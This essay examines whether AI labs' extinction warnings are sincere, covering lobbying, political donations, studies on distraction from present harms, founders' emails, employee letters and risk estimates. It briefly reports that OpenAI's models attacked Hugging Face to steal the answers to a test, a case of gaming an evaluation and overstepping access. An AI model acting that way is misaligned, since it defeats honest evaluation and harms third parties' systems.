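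Both networks then became more cautious. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by the cryptocurrency or AI industry had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

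These results don't show that voters want laws to prevent human extinction. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes the Democrats' winning control of Congress partly to anger about data centres. The donations are more informative because they show what the donors wanted. The largest sums from AI investors and executives went to a campaign against stricter rules.

| Firm | Leaders on extinction | SB 1047 | SB 53 | New York and Illinois laws | Political money |
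|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Opposed | Did not endorse; sought credit for following other rules | Supported New York's; Illinois unclear | $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Endorsed | Says it supported laws in several states | $40 million to Public First Action, barred from election use; $3.2 million from staff to super PACs |
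| Google | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement; Pichai mentions loss of control | Opposed | Did not endorse | Unclear | $250,000 to Public First from donors listed under DeepMind |
| Meta | Zuckerberg called takeover fears "more hysterical" than valid | Opposed | Did not endorse | Unclear, but funds opponents of strict state rules | $65 million to its own state super PACs |

### What is left of the capture claim?

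The labs' lobbying record counts against the simple capture claim. Two of the three labs whose chief executives signed the extinction statement opposed the first American bill that would have turned the warning into binding duties. Sacks and Ng may be right that some people use fear to promote regulation, but the industry has put most of its lobbying money and effort into preventing it.

A subtler version of the criticism is that labs warn in public to look responsible and then weaken the rules in private. OpenAI's record fits this quite well. It called for regulation but opposed SB 1047 and preferred federal bills that imposed no duties on it. But nearly every company wants to look responsible and have few duties, and this doesn't explain why a lab would mention extinction. A company that wants weak rules would do better to say, as Zuckerberg does, that there is nothing to fear. Perhaps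 the warnings give labs a say when officials write the rules, but judging by SB 1047, they also encourage legislators to write stricter ones.

A lab that believes its warnings might still oppose a bill because it is badly written, but that defence is more believable when the lab offers a binding alternative. Anthropic offered one in 2024, when it proposed liability for catastrophes, but OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 did not include one.

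Critics should also decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. If they treat a lab's support for a rule as proof of regulatory capture and its opposition as proof of hypocrisy, no lobbying record could count in the lab's favour.

### Is Anthropic sincere or seeking an advantage?

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's lobbying serves its own interests, because it has supported rules that it could easily afford to follow. It said in February that its policies were not for its own benefit and would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, but a company seeking an advantage would say the same.

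In August 2024, Anthropic told California Governor Gavin Newsom that detailed safety requirements were premature but might make sense in as little as two to three years. Almost two years later, it asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. It had announced the conditions for changing its mind before it knew whether it would be ahead of its rivals. But by 2026 it was also far richer and could bear the cost of such rules much more easily.

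Some of Anthropic's requests would help it commercially whatever their effect on safety. It wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. It also wants the government to curb distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Either fear of a careless race or a desire to protect sales of Claude could explain both requests.

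The two explanations predict different behavior from Anthropic on rules that would hurt it more than its competitors. A sincere company should still support liability for catastrophes now that it has much more to lose, and should accept a delay to its best model even when no rival has a comparable one. It should also keep asking for strict tests if it falls behind and the tests protect a competitor's lead. Researchers could compare its public statements with the amendments it requests in private, as Perrigo did with OpenAI. The most useful evidence would be its response to an actual bill that let officials block a release, especially if Claude were likely to be the first model they blocked.

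## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

The labs have mostly lobbied against binding rules. This counts against the capture claim, but it is consistent with the distraction claim, because a company that wants to avoid regulation may benefit from talking about a danger that is frightening, distant and hard to write laws about.

Critics describe several ways extinction warnings could distract from present harms. The simplest is that attention is limited. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who told people in 2023 to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Another explanation is that, as a writer for The Wire Science points out, it takes "far less sacrifice" for AI companies to raise a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harms they already cause. A company that admits its hiring software is biased has to fix it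 or withdraw it, but an executive can sign a statement about extinction without changing anything the company does.

Extinction warnings can also give AI labs more authority, because if the danger lies in machines that only a few labs can build, the labs' own staff look like the experts on it. People such as Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant, know about a different kind of harm from experience. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that grand talk about AI's future displaces democratic oversight and presents private companies as the rightful stewards of the technology.

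Lennard thinks talk of extinction is convenient for the executives whether or not they believe it. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties. If the executives hoped to change the subject, they failed, since two months later anger about data centres was still strong enough for Chow to count it among the reasons the Democrats won Congress.

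### The tobacco comparison

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies now delay regulation by pointing to a future harm much larger than the present ones. In his account, this is the opposite of the tobacco industry's method, which was to cast doubt on a present harm. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that the government might act on new scientific findings about smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them.

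Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about how executives behaved. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new language models, and none of them paused. He also claims that Musk had used the trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to derail plans for a high-speed railway in California.

We know what the cigarette companies decided at the Plaza, but Kayser-Bril has no similar record for AI. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. He also observes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, which he takes to show how new the AI companies' strategy is. But this is also a reason to doubt that the warnings are a strategy, because an industry with decades of experience of catastrophic risk evidently thought that talking about it was bad for business.

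Of the companies in his article, Meta behaves most like a cigarette maker. Its experts argued in court that the evidence of addictive design was too weak. But Meta's chief executive was among those who dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

Kayser-Bril's best political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning in a speech, praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence fits his theory, but OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the Act since 2022, so the companies already had a way to get what they wanted without mentioning extinction.

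### What would count as a distraction?

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of present harms, and they cite critics who say that California's SB 1047 steered the American debate towards hypothetical threats. Their review is good evidence of what these papers leave out, but it doesn't measure whether legislators neglected anything as a result. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) lists misallocated resources and public paralysis among the "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk, but he doesn't measure them either.

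The word "distraction" also assumes part of what critics need to prove. The accusation holds only if extinction warnings take attention from present harms and those harms deserve it more. Which deserves more attention depends on how large the risk of extinction is, and people already disagree about that. It is easier to test whether the warnings take attention away, by looking at readers, newspapers and legislatures separately.

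### Readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered their experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 10,800 people online through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

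Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines, with their opening lines, on one theme: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, AI's present harms, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten them from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

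The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Without such a correction, a few results would look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
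| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, the figures in the last four rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). They also rated those harms as somewhat more likely. The results of Study 3 should be less noisy, because it had more participants and each one rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one picked at random for each type of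 outcome. Study 3 found no drop, and its estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as the one in Study 2 unlikely.

Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. Someone can rate deepfakes nine out of ten and still spend the evening reading about superintelligence. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from months of coverage like that of autumn 2026.

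The experiments also cannot show what happens in newsrooms or parliaments. Hoes and Gilardi chose what participants read, so they did not test how an editor decides which story to drop from the front page or how a committee chair decides which bill gets a hearing. Hoes described the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that people who debate distant dangers do "not automatically" become less alert to current ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to Hoes's view, treating the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

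Newer research hasn't filled the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but its questions were about existential risk, so it can't show whether the audience came to care less about other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and argue that extinction has failed to mobilize the public, while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organizations, which have an interest in finding effective messages. If they are right, extinction warnings may be too weak to draw attention away from other concerns, though they wrote before Coxon's post reached 100 million people.

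### Newspapers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement of May 2023. Of the 16,312 articles that described some harm from AI, about half (50.6%) mentioned harms to society such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. These figures are rough because the AI model used to sort the harms put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories.

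Environmental damage appeared in 1.9% of the articles, so extinction got almost four times as much coverage. Critics who worry about data centres could fairly complain about that. But extinction didn't necessarily displace environmental damage in the news, and the press may have been slow to notice the electricity and water that AI uses.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team's study of six countries, compared American outlets by their politics. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI, they tended to focus on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about more ordinary failures, such as safeguards that are easy to break. Yet right-leaning outlets also gave more coverage to discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. If extinction crowded out present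 harms, they should have covered these topics less. Some of this coverage complained that chatbots are biased against conservatives, which is probably not the discrimination that most critics have in mind.

Neither study tracks coverage over time, which a test of distraction would need to do. Such a test would also have to count the articles about each harm, not just calculate their share of coverage. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles about AI's harms one year, 40 of them about bias, and 300 the next, 90 of them about bias. The share falls from 40% to 30%, but readers get more than twice as many articles about bias.

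*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. Journalists wrote more about danger afterwards, and they more often referred to "AI risks" without saying what the risks were. Such vague warnings may themselves be a distraction, since they alarm readers without identifying who is being hurt. But the comparison doesn't show that reporting on particular harms declined, and nobody seems to have counted stories about those harms before and after a surge in news about extinction warnings.

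### Legislators

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. They used Claude to classify the risks mentioned in each document and to judge whether the document set out detailed measures.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
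|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The scenario at the centre of most extinction warnings, an AI that pursues its own goals, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents. Privacy appears in almost five times as many. The critics have a stronger case if dangerous capabilities count as extinction talk, because these come up more often than discrimination. Environmental harm and jobs get little attention, but the collection mostly leaves out general laws, which may cover them.

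Hung and colleagues pool all six years, so we can't tell whether discrimination got less attention after 2023. It is also hard to say how legislators should divide their time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for their three greatest concerns, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 held four round tables on risk, three on subjects related to catastrophe and one on democracy, rights and fairness. Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes and digital copies of actors. Bernie Sanders warns about both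 extinction and unemployment. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that job and income losses make up 53% of what members say about AI's threats to work, but it looked only at discussions of work, where extinction would rarely come up.

There is even less evidence on whether the warnings draw money away from present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. One donor's grants are weak evidence about the whole field, and no study seems to have checked whether governments cut spending on present harms as talk of extinction grew.

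The claim about authority has somewhat better support. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified. Altman appeared at the first and Amodei at the second. She found that industry witnesses dominated and that senators largely passed over present harms, although one hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. She attributes this to arguments that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to stay ahead of China. Altman talked about curing cancer, and senators repeated such hopes as if they were facts. Her analysis supports critics who think the labs have too much influence over Congress, but it suggests that the labs gained that influence more by promising benefits than by warning of extinction.

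## Do people inside the labs believe the warnings?

Some critics think lab leaders don't believe their own warnings. If so, the leaders probably started warning only once they had something to sell, and are calmer in private than in public. Old interviews and blog posts are evidence about the first prediction, and emails that came out in a lawsuit are evidence about the second.

### What they said before the money

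Alexander claims that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. That is roughly right for some of them, but Amodei's early warnings were much milder than his recent ones.

On 27 October 2013 Amodei joined a long discussion of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and did not work in the AI industry. He mostly argued the less frightened side. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile and ends up filling the universe with smiling faces. Amodei found that sort of failure implausible, according to MIRI's summary (2014). He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make mistakes about how the world works, and so never become a threat.

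He did accept part of Yudkowsky's argument. In MIRI's transcript, he agrees that an AI could devote itself to making paperclips and that "in some mathematical sense" most possible AIs would be like that. So in 2013 he took the danger seriously enough to spend hours arguing about it, but he wasn't predicting doom.

By July 2017 Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a non-profit with about 55 staff. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), couldn't destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, and called it a "tail risk" that people should take seriously. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear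 as it got closer. Even then, he said, the precautions would have been worthwhile, just as it is sensible to install a fire alarm even if it only ever detects barbecue smoke. He added that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. He has since become extremely rich from a company trying to build it, though that doesn't show he was lying in 2017.

Shane Legg was already more alarmed in 2011, when he told an interviewer for LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely it was that humans would go extinct within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. But he already had a company by then. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates the interview to a year after he and others formed DeepMind. Worry about AI may even have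 helped them raise money, because Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute.

There is less evidence of what Hassabis himself believes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his co-founders asked Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. That request is consistent with a fear of extinction, but also with a fear that Google would sell the technology to armies.

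Elon Musk called superintelligence humanity's greatest existential threat in 2014, the year before he helped found OpenAI, and then gave $10 million of his own money to research on the danger, as *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts. He had also invested in DeepMind, so he had a small stake in the industry he was criticizing.

Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, when he published his own warning, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), in February 2015. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen than superhuman AI, but he ranked AI as the greater danger because it might kill every human, which a virus was unlikely to do. That June he told an audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", according to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015). The remark sounds like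 a joke, but Altman had recently invested in a company that he said was doing AI safety research, and he was about to start a much bigger one.

These statements are good evidence that the fear came before the wealth, but weaker evidence that several people reached it independently. In the second part of his 2015 essay, Altman thanked Amodei and two other participants in the 2013 discussion at MIRI for reading drafts.

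### Private emails from OpenAI's early years

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the emails its founders sent one another. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a lab in which "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In a November email that OpenAI has published, he planned to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Musk wrote the same month that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

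They also discussed how to announce the lab. Greg Brockman, another founder, thought the announcement should appeal mainly to researchers they might hire, while Musk also wanted the public to root for them. In December Musk wrote that the whole point of the press release was to attract top talent. The opening paragraphs that he and Altman drafted promised to benefit humanity and did not mention extinction. Nobody in these exchanges suggested that frightening people would help. The founders wrote about existential danger to each other and about benefits to the people they were trying to impress, which is close to the opposite of what you would expect if the warnings were hype.

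OpenAI's founders weren't always candid. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. This is a good example for critics who suspect OpenAI of saying one thing and planning another, but it concerns openness rather than the danger of AI. Sutskever was replying to an article arguing that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, and he treated that as a real possibility.

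The emails also show that the founders of a project to protect humanity were soon fighting over who would own it. By September 2017 they were negotiating over a for-profit company, and one proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever objected that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports. They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and pointed out that Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

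Alexander quotes a New Yorker report of a similar clash that year. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is accurate, some people at OpenAI were thinking mainly about catastrophe and others mainly about competition.

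Emails written at the time are better evidence of what people believed than what they later say in court. According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. He may well have been worried in 2015, but when he testified he owned a rival lab and was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, so a dramatic story about that mission suited him.

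Most of these emails date from 2015 to 2018, before OpenAI had a product that many people wanted. There is no similar collection from Anthropic, or from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT, when scaring people would have been far more profitable. The emails therefore can't show whether leaders who were sincere in 2015 had become cynical by 2025.

### What staff hear in private

Coxon's account covers some of the missing years, since he worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for the three years before he resigned. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from current and former lab employees who agreed with him. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that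 could kill everyone. Anna Wang, who had worked at DeepMind before Anthropic, said the view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

If the warnings were hype, insiders would exaggerate their fear, but Coxon describes them understating it. A critic could reply that understatement is good marketing too, because a calm executive who mentions a small chance of catastrophe is more believable than a panicking one. That may be true, but the executive would still be concealing fear rather than faking it.

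Coxon wanted to alarm people, which gave him a reason to stress how frightened his colleagues were, and nobody has published the conversations he describes. The people who replied in support were also self-selected, since an employee who thought the subject was silly had little to gain by contradicting a colleague in front of millions of people. Still, the labs have thousands of current and former employees, some of whom left on bad terms. An executive who laughed about extinction in private would run a considerable risk of one of them saying so publicly.

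Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so when the company went public. Nobody can offer Thomas that trade, which makes the question a little unfair but also means his offer costs him nothing. How Anthropic's employees use their money will be better evidence of their beliefs than statements about what they would give up.

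### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and warned that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow progress across the whole industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so.

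The AI workers' statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it. The statement appeared soon after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

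*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei, Coxon, Hubinger and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Some signatories were recruiters or sales staff rather than researchers. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

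The list doesn't include staff numbers, so we can only estimate what share of employees signed. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees at the time, about 11% of them signed on the first day. If OpenAI had 6,000, about 5.5% did. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, so well under 1% of their staff signed, though the share among those who build AI models must have been higher. Most lab employees didn't sign on the first day. Some presumably disagreed, but others may have been on holiday or unwilling to put their names to anything political.

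The statement is weaker evidence of private fear than the number of signatures suggests. A person worried only about cyberattacks or chaotic competition could sign it without thinking extinction at all likely. Signing also took little courage at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed too. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Both companies endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so an ambitious employee might have signed just to please the boss.

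That explanation doesn't work for the anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, because they can't win favour with a signature their boss can't see. It also fits Meta poorly, since its chief executive has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. When the extinction statement came out in May 2023, Time noted that no Meta employees had signed it. Some did sign the 2026 statement, which was milder and so easier to sign, but they were still departing from their company's public position.

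The statement's cautious wording also fits Coxon's account. In July, Hubinger and a thousand colleagues agreed to say, with his employer's approval, that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". His own post in September was far more frightening.

### How the leaders' tone has changed

Altman's public warnings became much milder after 2023, as OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable companies. In 2026 they grew stronger again. The day after the employees' statement came out, he told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials and that pacing it was "in everyone's interest". In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone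 to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused parts of its work on frontier models because of the Hugging Face attack. A pause is better evidence of concern than an essay because the company has to give something up.

Musk has gone from alarm to something like resignation. He signed a call for a pause in March 2023 and founded his own lab, xAI, the same year. While presenting a new model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Hassabis has changed less. He calls the risk non-zero but declines to give a number because it would suggest a precision that nobody has.

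Amodei has moved the other way, from describing a "tail risk" in 2017 to giving a 25% chance of things going really badly and calling for a slowdown. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he criticized people who call him a doomer. Axios reports that he had given its journalists similar warnings for years before September 2026.

Amodei's warnings grew louder as his company grew richer, which is awkward for Alexander's argument. But he had said in advance what would make him more worried. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarizes the views he gave the blogger jefftk in July 2017. Amodei thought that if AGI took a long time to arrive, researchers would probably have time to learn how to give AI systems complex goals safely. He thought the risk would be much higher if AGI came quickly, through extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling (training larger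 models with more computing power). AI has since developed much more like the second case, partly because of models Amodei helped to build. Someone who held his 2017 views and watched the next nine years should have become more worried, with or without a financial stake in AI.

As their companies grew, Altman and Amodei moved in opposite directions for years in how much they warned about AI. If money alone determined what leaders say, we might expect them to have moved in the same direction. A critic could plausibly answer that their interests differed, because Anthropic sells itself to businesses as the careful lab, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of ordinary users whom it would rather not frighten. But that answer makes the hype claim harder to test, because the claim can now explain both a leader who warns more and one who warns less. Differing interests also don't easily explain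 why leaders at both companies became more alarmed within a few months of each other in 2026, and the Hugging Face attack is a simpler explanation.

### Fear that suits the person who feels it

Sincere beliefs can also be self-serving. People who fear AI don't start AI labs if they think nobody should build it, but they sometimes do if they think they could build it more safely than anyone else. We should therefore expect lab founders to be both frightened and unusually confident in themselves, even if nobody is pretending.

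Altman argued in a May 2015 email that humanity won't stop developing AI, so someone other than Google should get there first. OpenAI began partly out of fear of DeepMind, and Anthropic began because its founders distrusted OpenAI. Each new lab gave the others another competitor to worry about.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to find reasons for what we already want to believe. Founders who want to build AI need to believe that someone will build it anyway and that they are the right people to do it, because those beliefs turn an exciting and very lucrative job into a duty. They don't especially need to believe that AI might kill everyone. If motivated reasoning has distorted the labs' thinking, the beliefs that make building AI a duty are the first to doubt. The danger may be real even if the argument that it obliges Amodei or Altman to build AI is bad.

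Motivated reasoning can still raise someone's estimate of extinction risk. People may be flattered to think their work will decide the fate of humanity, and a safety researcher who concluded that the danger was tiny would have to question whether their job was needed.

But it can also lower one, and for most lab employees the downward pressure is probably stronger. They enjoy the work, like their colleagues and own shares that may be worth millions. Someone who came to believe the company would more likely than not kill their children would find it very hard to keep working there. They could resign, as Coxon did, or find reasons to think the risk was smaller. Either way, the average estimate among those who remain would fall.

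An estimate of 10% to 25% is rather convenient for someone who works at a lab. It is high enough to make safety research seem urgent, but low enough that the person can keep helping to build AI and hope for the best. This doesn't show that the figure is wrong, and some people surely reached it honestly. An employee's stake in the subject could push the estimate down as well as up, so we can't assume it is too high.

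## What do critics of the labs and people who left them estimate?

Some people who gain nothing from the labs are more frightened than those who work there, though we would expect them to be calmer if the labs' interests explained the warnings. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, has given a 70% chance for a somewhat wider range of disasters. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said only "more than 10%".

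Worried people are more likely to resign, so this gap could exist even if a lab salary doesn't make people calmer. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 90 put the risk at 10% and ten put it at 70%. The average is 16%. If those ten resign, the average inside the lab falls to 10% and the average among those who left is 70%, though nobody has changed their mind.

Many people who distrust the labs also reject high estimates of extinction risk. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible. The table includes him and three better-known skeptics because a list of only those critics who fear extinction would prove very little.

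| Person | Estimate and date | Time frame and conditions | Employers | Money | Ties to the safety community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Human extinction, with no percentage (2025) | If anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" | MIRI | Book sales, nonprofit salaries | Yudkowsky's writing started the rationalist community |
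| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% that AI will "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity" (June 2024) | None given | OpenAI until 2024, now the AI Futures Project | Risked about $1.7 million but apparently kept it | Worked at a safety organization before OpenAI |
| Jacob Coxon | AI's builders believe it "could kill us all"; no percentage of his own (September 2026) | By the end of the decade | OpenAI, then Anthropic until September 2026 | Left before his Anthropic shares vested, kept OpenAI equity | Disputed; safety groups quickly shared his post |
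| Geoffrey Irving | "about a 50% chance we all die" (October 2026) | From smarter-than-human AI; the next two to ten years will decide | OpenAI, DeepMind, UK AI Security Institute, now Resolution | No sacrifice reported | Has worked on AI safety for almost a decade |
| Paul Christiano | "most people could die"; no percentage (September 2026) | If we lose control of a superintelligence | OpenAI until 2021, on its board since September 2026 | Left a lab job for a nonprofit | Founded an alignment nonprofit |
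| Sergiu Klainerman | Rejects the prediction; no percentage (2026) | That AI will "soon" kill us all | Princeton University | AI may threaten his profession | None known |
| Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender | Reject the premise; no percentage | – | Gebru: Google until 2020, now her own institute. Bender: University of Washington | Gebru lost her job at Google; Bender has a book to sell | Both are critics of it |
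| Arvind Narayanan | Thinks nobody can give a reliable probability (2024) | – | Princeton University | Book sales | Critic of its forecasts |

### The people who want to stop the labs

Yudkowsky and Soares are the most pessimistic people in the table, but their prediction applies only if someone builds superintelligence. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that they are right but thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will stop the work in time. That reader's extinction estimate would be 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%.

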